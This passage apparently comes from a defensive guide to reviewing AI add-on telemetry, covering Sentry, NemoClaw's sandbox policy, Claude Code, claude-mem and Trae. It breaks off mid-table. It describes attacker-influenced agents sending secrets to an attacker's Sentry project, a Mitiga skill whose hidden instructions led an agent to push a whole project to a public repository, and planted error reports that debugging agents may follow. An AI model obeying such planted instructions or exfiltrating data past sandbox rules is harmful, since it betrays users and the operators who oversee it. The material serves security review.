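Task Master calls all this "anonymous telemetry". Its developers provided a function that replaces the user's project path with eight characters of a hash. Someone who guessed the path could confirm it by calculating the same hash, but the hash reveals much less than the path itself. The "anonymous" label is still hard to defend, because the telemetry for a model call can include the user's ID on Hamster, a connected service for teams, and a requirements document will often name the company that wrote it.

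#### The opt-out check

Users who store their tasks locally can set `anonymousTelemetry` to false. Reduced to its logic, the code that checks this setting works as follows:

```
try:
    if user_has_opted_out():
        return
catch any error:
    continue

start_sentry()
```

If the check raises an error, the program starts Sentry anyway, which engineers call failing open. According to a comment in the source code, the developers chose this deliberately because the configuration might not be available yet and they wanted telemetry to work during start-up. A check that failed closed would leave Sentry off until the program had read the user's choice.

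The concern raised in the issue is therefore valid, but the start-up file alone doesn't show how often the fault occurs. The function that reads the setting is in another file. When it can't find the configuration, it might raise an error or return the default value. The default is on, so telemetry would stay on either way for a user whose opt-out the program couldn't find.

Task Master starts Sentry at most once in each run and doesn't check the telemetry setting again afterwards. If the check fails, telemetry stays on until the program exits, even if the configuration becomes readable later.

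A second apparent safeguard in the file never takes effect. It would stop the program if there were no DSN, and a comment beside it mentions users who have opted out, but the line before it always supplies the built-in DSN. For the same reason, setting the environment variable `SENTRY_DSN` to an empty value probably won't turn reporting off. A comment in the file names that variable as the default, but the code never reads it, and Sentry's client reads it only if the program supplies no DSN.

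#### Wrapping the server

Task Master also wraps its MCP server in Sentry's monitoring function. A reviewer might suspect that this wrapper reports tool calls even for users who have successfully opted out.

According to Sentry's documentation, a client with no DSN sends no events, and the recommended way to disable the client completely is to skip its start-up. Task Master's opt-out skips the start-up when it works. The wrapper takes a server and some recording options but has no destination of its own, so it should send nothing unless other code in the same process starts a Sentry client. The reviewer's attention therefore belongs mainly on the opt-out check.

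The wrapper may not record much even when Sentry is on. Sentry documents it for servers made with the official MCP library, while Task Master uses a separate library, FastMCP. According to the release note, the wrapper captures all tool interactions, but a reviewer should confirm in the wrapper's code that it recognises FastMCP servers.

#### Changes since the issue

The changelog for Task Master (*task-master-ai*) lists no change to telemetry from version 0.39.0 to 0.43.1. The only change listed for 0.43.1 has a lower number than the issue, so it can't have been a response to that issue. A reviewer assessing a later version would need to reread its start-up code.

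In a thorough fix, XcodeBuildMCP's developers turned off `sendDefaultPii`, breadcrumbs and the recording of tool inputs and outputs. They stopped attaching the user's name, home directory and other system details to reports, and changed the logging function so that it sends an error only when a developer asks for it. They added a filter for file paths, wrote tests for it and corrected documentation that had understated what the program collected.

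Task Master's set-up in that source code looks like excessive collection rather than covert exfiltration, because the code is plain and the release note names Sentry and mentions prompts and responses.

### Where tracing breaks

Tracing requires the code, but some programs create or download part of it while they run. Datadog found a package called `colorsapi` that extracted hidden code from an image. That code fetched more code from a web address, but the address no longer worked when Datadog's analysts tried it, so they couldn't examine the next stage. In a case like this, a reviewer can't list the sinks or the data sent to them. The reviewer should report that the program runs code nobody can inspect, which error reporting doesn't need to do.

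Bundled and minified files are a milder problem. A bundler combines a program and its libraries into one file, and a minifier shortens that file, mostly by removing spaces and comments and renaming variables. Setting names and addresses usually remain intact, so a search for `sendDefaultPii` or `ingest` still works. However, the reviewer loses the developers' explanations. In Task Master's minified code, for example, the opt-out check is just an empty error handler, while the readable version includes the developers' reason for it.

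A reviewer can use the public source code as a guide to a minified package, but users install the package, and the two may differ. Datadog lists a mismatch between the dependency files in the source and the package as a possible sign that an attacker has tampered with a legitimate package.

A reviewer can't trace everything that free-text error messages might contain, even when all the code is readable, because the program and any of its libraries can write them. By default, recent versions of Sentry's client also append the hostname to generic messages about failed web requests, so a failed call to a company's internal server can put that server's name into the report.

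Taint tools cannot handle error messages well. A rule that treats every message as tainted flags almost all crash reporters, including those that collect little, such as SonarSource's, while a rule that treats messages as clean misses a configuration error that quotes a password. It is more practical to read the error handling around logins and configuration files, where secrets are most likely to appear, and to check whether the telemetry includes error messages at all. Astro, a tool for building websites, excludes stack traces and unsanitised error messages from its telemetry.

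The last difficulty arises when a server controls settings that would otherwise be in the code. Cobo's *Get telemetry config* documents a request that a command-line tool for Cobo's crypto wallet can make to the company's server. The reply contains an on/off flag for telemetry and the upload address. With this design, a reviewer can still list the fields the program can send, but can't tell from the package whether it will send them or where.

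If the server could also name the files or environment variables to collect, the payload would have no fixed list of fields. The reviewer would have to assume that the payload could include anything the process can read, and that the maker could change what is collected without releasing a new version.

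## Does a familiar hostname show who receives the data?

A familiar hostname identifies at most the operator of the server. Sentry, for example, collects crash reports on servers it runs for many customers, and any of them could be the recipient. A call to Sentry therefore does not show that the program is reporting a crash to its maker.

### What endpoint lists are good for

An endpoint list pairs hostnames with their purposes. Companies turn these lists into allowlists of destinations that a scanner treats as safe or a network policy lets through. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* listed seven hosts for Claude Code, including `api.anthropic.com` for model requests, `claude.ai` for signing in and `downloads.claude.ai` for updates and plugins. A reviewer can check a program's addresses against such a list in minutes. Legitimate software mostly contacts its maker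 and a few well-known services, so the list usually accounts for most of the traffic and leaves only a few hosts to investigate.

An unlisted host deserves attention even if it turns out to be harmless. In mid-2026, a Cursor user noticed connections to three hosts that were missing from the list in Cursor's settings. Cursor replied in the forum thread *Cursor connects to multiple undocumented domains* that all three were legitimate and that the published list was incomplete. One, `metrics.cursor.sh`, received error and crash reports from Sentry's client.

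The user then monitored that host for about three weeks. Cursor connected every 5 to 30 minutes, and on the hour when idle overnight. Cursor said that Sentry's client was keeping a session open and that no code, prompts or file contents went there. This explanation is plausible, but neither the hostname nor the timing can confirm it, and Cursor asked the user for payload sizes. The hostname was also a poor guide to the software behind it, so a reviewer who searched only for `sentry.io` could have missed these connections.

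Cursor advised customers with strict networks to allow everything under `*.cursor.sh`. This saves work, but the wildcard also allows hosts that nobody has examined, including any that Cursor adds later.

Some lists classify a host by the kind of service it offers. Safer-Networking's *Sentry Telemetry* explains that its privacy tool, Anti-Beacon, blocks Sentry's hosts because Sentry is a monitoring and error-reporting service. That works for a user who wants no telemetry, whoever receives it, but it doesn't help a reviewer separate a maker's crash reports from data theft, because the Sentry host would get the same label in both cases.

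Multi-tenant services are harder to judge because many unrelated customers receive data at the same host. Sentry is one such service, and Anthropic's list included others. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.116 needed `storage.googleapis.com` for installation and updates, and Google's customers all store files there. Claude Code also fetches its changelog from `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which serves files from any public GitHub repository. Anthropic's description of each host is accurate for Claude Code, but it doesn't cover how another program might use the same host.

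### NemoClaw and sentry.io

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs AI agents in a sandbox that limits which files they can open and which servers they can reach. Its network policy denies all connections by default, so if an agent tries to contact an unlisted host, an enforcement layer called OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator to approve or deny it.

In early 2026, the baseline policy included three hosts for Claude Code. In *fix(security): replace method wildcards with explicit GET+POST in baseline policy*, stikman28 (2026) labelled `api.anthropic.com` as the Claude interface, `statsig.anthropic.com` as telemetry and `sentry.io` as crash reporting. The labels described how Claude Code used the hosts, but the rules allowed every HTTP method, including DELETE. In late March, stikman28 proposed allowing only GET, which asks a server for something, and POST, which sends it data. This would have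 prevented destructive requests without limiting who could receive a report.

The title of issue #1437 described the baseline as allowing POST to any path on `sentry.io`, with "Potential Data Exfiltration". On 7 April, ColinM-sys (2026) argued in pull request #1565, *fix(policy): block POST to sentry.io to prevent multi-tenant data exfiltration*, that any client with a project ID can post to any Sentry project. An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore send environment variables or file contents to a project the attacker owns, and the network policy would handle this as an ordinary crash report.

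The policy also let only Claude Code's own executable contact the host. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, OpenShell identifies the program by its path and a hash of its file, and denies the request if someone has replaced the file. This limits which program can send data to Sentry, but the data can still go to any Sentry project.

#### Why path rules weren't enough

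A network policy can also restrict the path, the part of the address after the hostname, but only if a proxy decrypts the traffic. Unless the policy names a protocol to inspect, OpenShell checks only the host, port and program, then forwards the traffic without decrypting it. An earlier change, #1214, had turned on inspection for `sentry.io`, so OpenShell could apply rules to individual requests.

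By the time NVIDIA merged a fix, pull request #1625, the baseline no longer allowed POST to every path, only to `/api/*/envelope/**` and `/api/*/store/**`, where Sentry receives events. These rules kept an agent away from the rest of Sentry's site, but the first asterisk in each matches any project ID, so the agent could still send data to an attacker's project.

According to the comment in NemoClaw's merged policy, path restrictions "cannot fix this" because the project ID is part of the URL and no server-side list of legitimate projects exists. This is true of a rule with a wildcard, but a rule with one exact project ID would reject requests to every other project because the ID is in the URL. NVIDIA would have had to obtain Claude Code's project ID and update the rule whenever Anthropic changed it. If NVIDIA missed an update, crash reports would stop, just as they do when the policy blocks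 them all.

ColinM-sys said path patterns can't solve the problem "on their own" because the policy engine has no list of legitimate projects. Solving it also requires information about the maker's project, which a static reviewer can often find in the released software.

#### What NVIDIA changed, and what it lost

The merged change removed both POST rules and allowed only GET requests to `sentry.io`, at any path. The developers added a long comment to keep anyone from restoring POST just to fix crash reporting. They also added automated tests that fail if a POST rule returns. ColinM-sys had run similar tests against the old policy and confirmed that they failed. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* then listed the host as "GET only".

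As a result, the policy silently drops Claude Code's crash reports inside the sandbox, so Anthropic doesn't learn of faults there. According to the comment, this is the right trade-off for a sandbox meant to prevent data from leaving. The trade-off is reasonable because Claude Code can work without sending crash reports.

The developers based NemoClaw's block on what the host would permit, though, and did not accuse Claude Code of stealing anything. The block is therefore not evidence against a program that uses Sentry. An allowlist entry does not show that an endpoint is safe, either, and NVIDIA now warns that every allowed endpoint is a possible route for exfiltration.

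NVIDIA later went further in the October 2026 version of its *Network Policies*, where the baseline lists no hosts for Claude Code or Sentry. An operator who wants to run Claude Code with its own credentials can add a preset that covers its model, telemetry and crash-report hosts. But NemoClaw also offers a "Personal" tier that lets every program in the sandbox reach almost any host on the two standard web ports without a prompt. So a reviewer can't assume that NemoClaw will contain a suspicious add-on without knowing which tier the operator chose.

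### Is a GET request harmless?

A request can carry data in its headers and URL parameters as well as its body, according to Authensor (2026), which makes security controls for agents. The merged comment calls GET "harmless for exfil" because a GET request has no body, but an API key is often only a few dozen characters long and fits easily in a URL.

ColinM-sys acknowledged part of this, writing that the maximum URL length limits how much data a GET request can carry. That makes it awkward to copy a whole codebase, but a password fits in one URL, and a program can send more than one request. NemoClaw's rule allowed GET requests to every path, so it didn't restrict the text in the URL.

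Whether such a secret would reach an attacker depends on the host. If the attacker runs the server, its ordinary access log can record the URL. At `sentry.io`, the log belongs to Sentry, and other customers normally cannot read it. A secret in a GET request would reach an attacker's project only if Sentry accepted events by GET. ColinM-sys stated that the realistic channels all use POST, but the tests examined the policy file, not how Sentry's servers behave.

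GET access to Sentry was therefore probably a small risk, but the absence of a request body is a weak reason to think so. A GET-only rule would offer little protection at a service that shows each customer every request made to that customer's address. NemoClaw's set-up screen labels GET-only access "read", which describes what the server is supposed to do with the request, but the request can still carry data out.

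The benefit of keeping GET access was also uncertain. ColinM-sys wanted to preserve any read-only functions in Sentry's client, such as fetching public configuration, but didn't show that Claude Code used one. When NVIDIA removed `sentry.io` from the baseline, it removed GET access too. In static review, a GET request needs the same tracing as a POST request, including every value in the URL and headers.

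### One company's host, several kinds of data

When a hostname belongs to a single company, a reviewer can tell who operates the server but can still be misled about what data is sent there. In the May list, Anthropic gave only one purpose for `api.anthropic.com`, which was requests to the Claude API. According to Anthropic's account of data use from the same period, the host also receives `/feedback` reports and the site-name checks made before web fetches. Blocking the host to stop one of these flows would also block the model for anyone who connects to Anthropic directly.

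Path rules are more useful for `api.anthropic.com` than for Sentry. After the April change, NemoClaw allowed Claude Code to send POST requests to `api.anthropic.com` only on the paths for using the model. Anthropic runs the whole host, so the path distinguishes model use from other purposes. At Sentry, an attacker's project and the software maker's project use the same kind of path for the same purpose, with only the project ID differing.

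A familiar host can also cause a false alarm. A company might use Claude through Amazon Bedrock to keep its prompts from going to Anthropic's own interface, then suspect a leak when its security team sees Claude Code contacting `api.anthropic.com`. The request may be the site-name check, which Claude Code still sends to that host by default. According to an early December version of Anthropic's network guidance, Claude Code also contacts that host to check whether fast mode is available, even if the company routes model requests through a gateway.

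A model provider's hostname also doesn't show whose account is being used, because many customers use the same interface with different keys. NVIDIA warns that adding a provider's host to the policy by hand could let an agent use a stolen or hardcoded key. The request would then go to the expected company, but under someone else's account. NemoClaw reduces this risk for the connections it manages by keeping the real key outside the sandbox. The agent has only a placeholder, which OpenShell replaces with the real key as the request leaves.

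A reviewer should check whose key an add-on uses to call a model provider, because the hostname is the same either way. If the add-on uses the user's own key, the prompt goes to the user's account. If it contains a key from its maker, the prompt goes to the maker's account, and the maker may be able to see usage or logs.

The table applies these distinctions to the hosts discussed so far.

| Host | What the name establishes | What remains open |
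|---|---|---|
| `sentry.io` | Sentry runs the service | Which customer receives the event |
| `o1158394.ingest.us.sentry.io` | Sentry runs the service, for a numbered organisation | The organisation's name, and which project |
| `metrics.cursor.sh` | The host is under Cursor's domain | The software behind it, and what it receives |
| `api.anthropic.com` | Anthropic runs the service | Which type of data, and whose account |
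| `storage.googleapis.com` | Google runs the service | Whose storage area |

These readings assume that the name is genuine and not a lookalike domain, which imitates a familiar one.

### When a setting chooses the destination

A program with legitimate telemetry code can still send data to the wrong party, because the destination address may be set outside the code. Sentry advises developers to read the DSN, which contains this address, from an environment variable. This is convenient for a company with separate test and production projects, but it lets anyone who can set the variable choose where the data goes.

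Claude Code has a feature that could be misused in this way. Companies can configure it to use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, to export metrics, event logs and traces to their own server, called a collector. Some environment variables set the collector's address, and others control whether the export includes prompts and the contents of tool calls. Claude Code redacts that content in traces by default.

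Coding agents also read settings from the repository they work in. If Claude Code accepted telemetry settings from there, a stranger could publish a repository whose settings file turned on the export, included prompts in it and named the stranger's server. When someone opened that repository in Claude Code, it could send their work to the stranger, even with no malicious code in either.

Claude Code ignores the OpenTelemetry exporter variables in a repository's two settings files, `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json`. Anthropic says this is to stop a repository from turning telemetry on, choosing where it goes or capturing content. Developers can set the variables in their shell or in the settings file in their home directory, and administrators can set them for a whole organisation. A repository can still turn an export off, unless a higher-priority setting prevents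 it. An attacker could use this to hide activity from an employer's monitoring, but not to receive the data.

Claude Code also doesn't pass OpenTelemetry variables to the programs it starts, including MCP servers. An MCP server that exports telemetry must get its destination from another source, so the reviewer has to look for it separately.

#### Locking the collector

Organisations also need to stop individual settings from overriding the collector they chose. OpenTelemetry allows one general address and separate addresses for metrics, logs and traces. Before version 2.1.217, Claude Code sent logs to a separate address if a developer had set one, even if the administrator had set a general address. Since that version, Claude Code removes all of these overrides when the administrator sets an address.

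If the administrator supplies a login token for the collector but a developer supplies the address, Claude Code could send the company's token to a server the company didn't choose. To prevent this, it now removes developers' addresses whenever the administrator sets such a credential. Until version 2.1.251, a separate address for a detailed tracing feature, still in beta, could still redirect logs and traces.

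These changes affect where the data goes but not what it contains. The version number is therefore part of a reviewer's finding, because an older copy of Claude Code can send data to a different recipient under the same settings.

An allowlist may not catch a wrong collector either. The Claude Desktop app doesn't check telemetry exports against the list of hosts that the agent may contact. The firewall of the company using the app must allow the collector, but an administrator who reads only the agent's list won't see the collector.

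The protection for repositories also has limits outside telemetry. A proxy relays a program's traffic, so whoever sets its address can influence the route even when the destination stays the same. Claude Code ignores proxy and certificate settings from a repository in Desktop sessions where the app manages the connection to the model provider, but it accepts them from any settings file in local coding sessions where the user signs in through claude.ai. A reviewer should therefore also check a repository's settings files for proxy and certificate settings.

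### Checking the recipient

For a multi-tenant service, the most useful evidence is the identifier of the customer's account or project. With Sentry, this means reading the project ID at the end of the DSN, and the organisation number in the hostname if there is one. Consider two invented DSNs, one from a maker's official release and the other from a copy of the same add-on on another site:

```
official: https://key-a@o1001.ingest.us.sentry.io/2001
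copy:     https://key-b@o1009.ingest.us.sentry.io/3007
```

An allowlist entry for `*.ingest.us.sentry.io` would accept both the original's endpoint and the copy's, but the identifiers show that the copy reports to a different organisation and project. Whoever made the copy may have had a good reason, such as wanting crash reports for their own modified version. Still, the copy's reports no longer go to the original maker, and the reviewer needs to know who receives them.

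The comparison is hard to fool because copying the official identifiers would send the data to the real maker. The reviewer needs an official release from a source they trust, such as the maker's download page. The public source code may not be enough, because identifiers can be inserted during the build, as with rtk's ping. *Integrate Sentry error tracking across Electron and Rust* (jh-block, 2026) proposed inserting the DSN the same way when adding Sentry to goose, an AI agent. The client's `tunnel` and `transport` settings can override the normal route, so a matching DSN identifies the recipient only if the code doesn't change those settings.

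A small developer's first add-on may have no earlier release to compare it with, and the numeric identifiers in its DSN don't name their owner. The reviewer can look for the same numbers in the developer's other software or ask the developer to confirm them. If neither works, the reviewer can accurately report only that the program sends data to a Sentry project whose owner is unverified. Guessing the owner can lead to mistakes. The user who noticed Joplin's connection to Sentry suspected Electron, the framework the app runs on, but Joplin's own developer had added the Sentry client.

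The reviewer also needs to know who can change the destination after approval.

| Where the address is set | Who can change it | What the reviewer should read |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The maker, in a new release | The package that users install |
| Build settings | Whoever builds the program | The released program |
| Environment variable | The user, an administrator or the program that starts this one | Launch scripts and settings files |
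| File in a repository | Anyone who can edit the repository | The file, and whether the program accepts the setting |
| Reply from a server | Whoever controls that server | The code that requests and uses the reply |

An address fixed in the released program is the easiest to approve, because changing the recipient requires a new release. If a variable or a server sets the address, the approval should state the expected value and who controls it.

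Comparing versions can reveal a change of recipient that a list of hosts would miss. A new project ID can have an ordinary cause, such as the maker moving to a new Sentry account. NVIDIA openly documented a change of receiver for NemoClaw's telemetry. It first stated in release notes that the software sent records of completed operations to a fixed test receiver and that production delivery wasn't enabled. Later documentation lists a fixed production receiver. Both receivers belong to NVIDIA, so the data still goes to the same company. A change that appears in no release note, or that comes with new payload fields, needs an explanation from the maker.

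The reviewer's findings can then make a network policy more precise. According to NVIDIA's *Common NemoClaw Integration Policy Examples*, OpenShell shows the operator a blocked request's host, port and program, and its method and path when available. An operator who has the approved project ID can compare it with the path. Without that ID, the operator can tell only that a program is trying to contact Sentry. A hasty approval can last because OpenShell adds the endpoint to the sandbox's policy, where it stays through restarts and rebuilds until someone removes it or destroys and recreates the sandbox.

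A public DSN also lets strangers write false reports into a project. An AI agent that reads these reports while debugging may follow instructions hidden in the text. The news site Forkast reports that Tenet Security, which described this problem in June 2026, found 2,388 organisations with publicly discoverable DSNs.

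## Do disclosure and an off switch show that reporting is benign?

When a maker publishes a description of its telemetry, such as a list of the fields it sends, reviewers can compare the description with the code and record a match or a mismatch. Without one, a reviewer who finds an add-on sending its version number and a random ID can only judge whether that seems reasonable.

Users can also compare the notice with the code. In the forum thread *Allow AI Assistant Telemetry To Be Disabled*, a user of the Unity game engine described reading the code of its AI Assistant package, which sent telemetry to a Unity host even when the model came from another company. The user thought the notice people agree to understated how much Unity logs. Anyone with the notice and the package can check that specific complaint.

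### Turning claude-mem's promises into checks

claude-mem is an add-on that gives coding agents a memory of earlier sessions. It sends telemetry to PostHog by default, and its developers document this in unusual detail. claude-mem's *Telemetry* lists more than 70 permitted fields and, separately, the data that the developers promise never to collect. It also describes a question in the installer and several ways to opt out. One is `DO_NOT_TRACK`, an environment variable meant as a shared opt-out for many programs.

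| Promise | Check on the code |
|---|---|
| Only the listed fields leave the machine | Compare the filter's own list with the published one, and confirm that every event passes through the filter |
| Each field holds a number, a yes/no value or a value from a fixed set | Confirm that the filter tests values as well as field names |
| No prompts, source code or project names | Trace error messages, which are the only free text |
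| The installer asks about telemetry | Look for events that the installer can send before it asks |
| `DO_NOT_TRACK` overrides everything else | Confirm that the program checks this variable first, for usage events and errors alike |
| PostHog discards the sender's IP address | None, because this happens on PostHog's servers |

Comparing the fields reveals a small discrepancy before the reviewer opens the code. The developers state that the filter drops any field missing from their table, but their list of events includes `total_cost_usd`, `top_model` and several other fields that the table omits. Either the filter allows more than the table shows, or these values never arrive. Most of the missing fields are totals and averages of listed ones, so the most likely explanation is that the table is incomplete. The filter's own list would show which fields it allows.

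A filter that checks only field names can also let through unexpected values. The `model` field, for example, holds the name of the language model in use. If a company names a private model after a secret project, that name could get through unless the code also checks it against a fixed list of allowed names.

claude-mem handles error messages separately because they can't come from a fixed set. It replaces the home directory with `~`, shortens full file paths to their last part, and removes email addresses, IPv4 addresses, keys and login details in URLs. It then limits the message to 500 characters. None of these rules detects prompts or source code, which the developers promise never leave the machine, so an error message that quoted part of a prompt could get past all of them. A shortened path can also reveal a project's name if the message refers to the project's own folder.

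The developers disclose this risk. They describe error messages as an exception to their usual policy, provide a separate switch for them, and warn that they can't selectively delete a message once PostHog has it. The reviewer should report that the promise is broader than the rules that enforce it.

### Testing an off switch

A reviewer can test an off switch without running the program by checking three conditions:

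1. Every telemetry sink lies behind the switch.
2. The switch takes effect before the program sends its first event.
3. If the program can't read the setting, telemetry stays off.

To check that the setting controls every sink, the reviewer starts at each sink and traces the code back to the setting. Starting at the setting would miss any sink it doesn't control. In claude-mem, all events should go through one function, `instrument()`, so the reviewer can search for calls to PostHog anywhere else. PostHog's client can also capture errors automatically, and those reports need the same check.

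An otherwise working off switch can fail if the program sends data before the user has a chance to opt out. claude-mem's installer asks about telemetry at the end of installation, but the program also has an event for failed installations. If an installation stops early, the program might send that event before the user has answered. The reviewer has to read the installer to find out. A user who set `DO_NOT_TRACK` beforehand should be protected either way.

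Upgrades need separate review. When claude-mem first starts after an upgrade from a version without telemetry, it sends daily activity counts for the earlier period, including numbers of sessions and prompts but no text. Opting out keeps this history private only if the user does so before that first start, and opting back in later sends it then.

The third condition depends on a few lines of code. This version fails open:

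```
setting = "on"
try:
    setting = read_setting("telemetry")
catch any error:
    log("could not read setting")

if setting != "off":
    start_telemetry()
```

This version fails closed:

```
setting = "off"
try:
    setting = read_setting("telemetry")
catch any error:
    log("could not read setting")

if setting == "on":
    start_telemetry()
```

The two versions differ only in the starting value and the final comparison. If the settings file is damaged, the first starts telemetry and the second doesn't. The same happens if the user writes "false" where the program expects "off". Task Master's opt-out check fails open this way.

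A program can have telemetry on by default and still fail closed. The installer can ask the user and write "on" to the settings file unless the user refuses. If the setting is later missing or unreadable, something has gone wrong, so the program sends no telemetry.

claude-mem works differently. If its settings file records no choice, telemetry is on, and the developers say so. A user who opts out and later deletes the file therefore loses the opt-out, unless an environment variable also keeps telemetry off. The reviewer should also read what the code does with a damaged file, which may have held a refusal.

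Setting `CLAUDE_MEM_TELEMETRY` to 1 turns telemetry on even if the file disables it, and only `DO_NOT_TRACK` overrides that setting. Reviewers should therefore search launch scripts for anything that sets this variable.

### The Trae case

Trae is an AI code editor that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, built on the open-source part of Visual Studio Code. According to the directory entry *Trae / Trae Agent*, ByteDance announced in August 2026 that it was merging Trae into its Doubao platform. A year earlier, Trae was the subject of a public dispute about an off switch.

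In July 2025, a developer known as segfault22 reported in *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork* that Trae kept sending data to ByteDance after the user had disabled telemetry. The developer used Fiddler to record the web traffic Trae still sent with the telemetry options turned off. Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* reports about 500 calls totaling 26 MB in seven minutes. The developer also found that Trae sent batches of data more often with telemetry off than with it on.

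The captured requests included hardware details, persistent identifiers for the user and machine, the user's name, time spent in the editor and the file types in use. Neowin also lists project information and obfuscated file paths.

A reader on Hacker News, where the developer had announced the findings, objected to the test. In a screen recording, Trae asked for a restart after each change of setting, and the developer clicked "cancel". The developer then closed and reopened the window, but the reader wasn't sure that this restarted the relevant parts of the program. The developer, segfault22, replied that the telemetry was the same with and without a full restart, and that they had cancelled the prompts because they wanted to change both settings first.

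#### ByteDance's answer

ByteDance didn't deny that Trae sent telemetry with the switch off. By 30 July it had explained on the settings screen that the switch controlled only telemetry collected through the Visual Studio Code framework, and that other Trae tools would continue to collect theirs. Windows Central reproduces this explanation in *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code*. It asked which other tools collected telemetry, but the article contains no answer. ByteDance gave a similar explanation in TechRadar's *ByteDance AI tool Trae caught collecting user data* and added that it stored the data in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia.

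An earlier, separate analysis makes this explanation plausible. In March 2025, the security company Unit 221B intercepted traffic from Trae's macOS version and examined the program itself. Unit 221B's *Unveiling Trae* identifies two of ByteDance's own telemetry packages, one for errors and performance and one for user behaviour. Trae also contacted a Microsoft telemetry host, probably through the code it had inherited. A switch inherited from Visual Studio Code wouldn't control ByteDance's packages unless ByteDance connected them to it. A static reviewer could look for this gap by tracing each package's sending code back to the setting.

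Unit 221B reported telemetry about every 30 seconds while the editor was idle, although the five posts in its published timeline average about a minute apart. It also saw whole files pass between Trae's processes on the same computer but couldn't establish whether any file contents left the machine. Its analysis supports the claim that separate ByteDance telemetry exists, but it doesn't confirm the July measurements because Unit 221B reported no test of the off switch.

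#### Other reasons for traffic

A program can still contact its maker for many other reasons after a user turns telemetry off. Unit 221B found that Trae used separate addresses for telemetry, configuration, update checks and feature flags (settings that let ByteDance turn functions on and off remotely). An editor with AI features also still has to send requests to a model.

Some makers provide separate switches for this reason. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a library for training language models, lists one environment variable that disables telemetry and another that disables all network calls to the company's model hub. A user who sets only the first should still expect traffic to the hub.

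The 500 calls alone therefore can't establish that the switch failed. The contents of the requests are much better evidence, because an update check doesn't need to report how long someone has had a window in focus. ByteDance's explanation then confirmed the main point.

#### What stands

The developer later corrected one accusation. According to the original report, Trae's Discord server muted people for a week for using the word "track", which looked like censorship of privacy complaints. Windows Central reports that the developer traced the mute to the word "tokens", apparently because of a filter against talk of cryptocurrency.

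| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Trae sent telemetry with the switch off | Stands, and ByteDance confirmed it |
| About 500 calls and 26 MB in seven minutes | One developer's measurement, which includes any traffic that wasn't telemetry |
| Turning telemetry off increased it | One developer's observation, with no known cause |
| The switch was "purely cosmetic" | Too strong if, as ByteDance says, it controlled the Visual Studio Code part |
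| Discord muted people for the word "track" | Withdrawn |
| Trae sent users' source code as telemetry | Not established by either analysis |

On this evidence, Trae's telemetry was excessive collection, because an identifiable maker took more data than its users had reason to expect. The evidence doesn't show whether ByteDance meant to mislead anyone or kept an inherited switch without adapting it. As a remedy, ByteDance announced a change to the wording but not to what Trae sent, which made the description more accurate but gave users no new way to refuse.

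### Declarations that a machine can check

Comparing a page of prose with code takes time, so some researchers want add-ons to declare their behaviour in a form that software can check. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents a tool called SkillFortify that does this for agent skills and MCP server configurations. It considers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, environment variables and the command shell. For each one, it assigns an access level on a scale where every level includes those below it:

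NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

The tool works in three steps. It first infers the access that a skill needs from what the skill contains. A web address implies at least READ access to the network, for example, and a POST request implies WRITE. It then searches for known dangerous patterns, such as a command that downloads code and runs it immediately. Finally, if the skill declares its capabilities, the tool checks that for every resource *r*:

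inferred(*r*) ≤ declared(*r*)

Any resource that fails this test is a violation. For example, if a skill declares READ access to the network but contains a POST request, the tool infers WRITE access and reports a violation.

Bhardwaj proves that a skill with no violations can't exceed its declared access if the tool has found all the relevant operations. The proof doesn't cover commands that the skill assembles at runtime or addresses that it reads from a file.

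#### SkillFortify's results

Bhardwaj tested the tool on 540 constructed skills, half of them malicious. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the benign ones, for 100% precision and 92.59% recall. Its F1 score, which balances the two, was 96.15%. The tool caught 28 of 30 skills that stole data through ordinary web requests and 29 of 30 that stole credentials.

These figures are little evidence of the value of declarations, because the search for dangerous patterns alone caught all 250. Another rule, meant to follow information towards the network, fired 44 times, but only on skills that the pattern search had already caught. Bhardwaj reports this and describes the formal part of the tool as providing a guarantee about access, not additional detections. The perfect precision is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bhardwaj generated the benign skills to contain nothing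 malicious and acknowledges that real ones, which routinely use the network, would be a harder test.

The access levels are too broad to distinguish telemetry from exfiltration, much as GuardDog 3.0's rules are. An add-on that sends crash reports and uses an API key only to log in needs READ access to environment variables and WRITE access to the network, and so does one that sends the key to an attacker. If both declare that access, both pass the comparison, because the declaration doesn't include the destination or the payload.

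#### Skills that declare nothing

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard for agent skills requires even less disclosure, only a name and a description. An optional field, `allowed-tools`, lists the tools that a skill may use, but the standard doesn't oblige the host program to enforce it. Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it. A reviewer who approves a skill because of this field therefore needs to know which program will run the skill.

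The security company Mitiga demonstrated what can happen without a declaration of network behaviour. Mitiga's *007* describes a skill that appeared to help developers write tests. The researchers ran it in Cursor, where the agent wrote good tests and then, following instructions near the end of the skill, pushed the entire project to a public repository that stood in for an attacker's. The user had to respond only four times, and the skill's audit log stayed empty. (Mitiga describes publishing such a skill in a public catalogue, with fake ratings, only as a scenario.)

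Developers' agents push code to GitHub all the time, so the push itself wasn't unusual. Li and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of theft requires a reference for what a skill's file access and network activity should look like, which skills don't currently provide. A person reading Mitiga's instructions can see that writing tests doesn't require publishing the project, but an automated check has no such reference to compare the instructions with.

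Li and colleagues suggest requiring skills to declare the files they will read and the endpoints they will contact. This would require a change to the standard and more work from skill authors, but a testing skill that declared no outside contacts would then fail as soon as a tool found the push. An attacker could still declare `github.com`. As with Sentry, the host wouldn't identify the recipient, so a useful declaration would also have to name the account or repository.

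### How much a promise proves

A mismatch between the disclosure and the code is stronger evidence of theft than a match is of honest reporting. Most honest makers describe their telemetry correctly, so a mismatch is unusual among them. A match is common among both honest makers and thieves, because a thief can describe ordinary telemetry correctly while stealing data elsewhere in the program.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 add-ons are malicious, and that 5% of the honest add-ons and 40% of the malicious ones break a promise about telemetry.

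| Result of the check | Honest add-ons | Malicious add-ons | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
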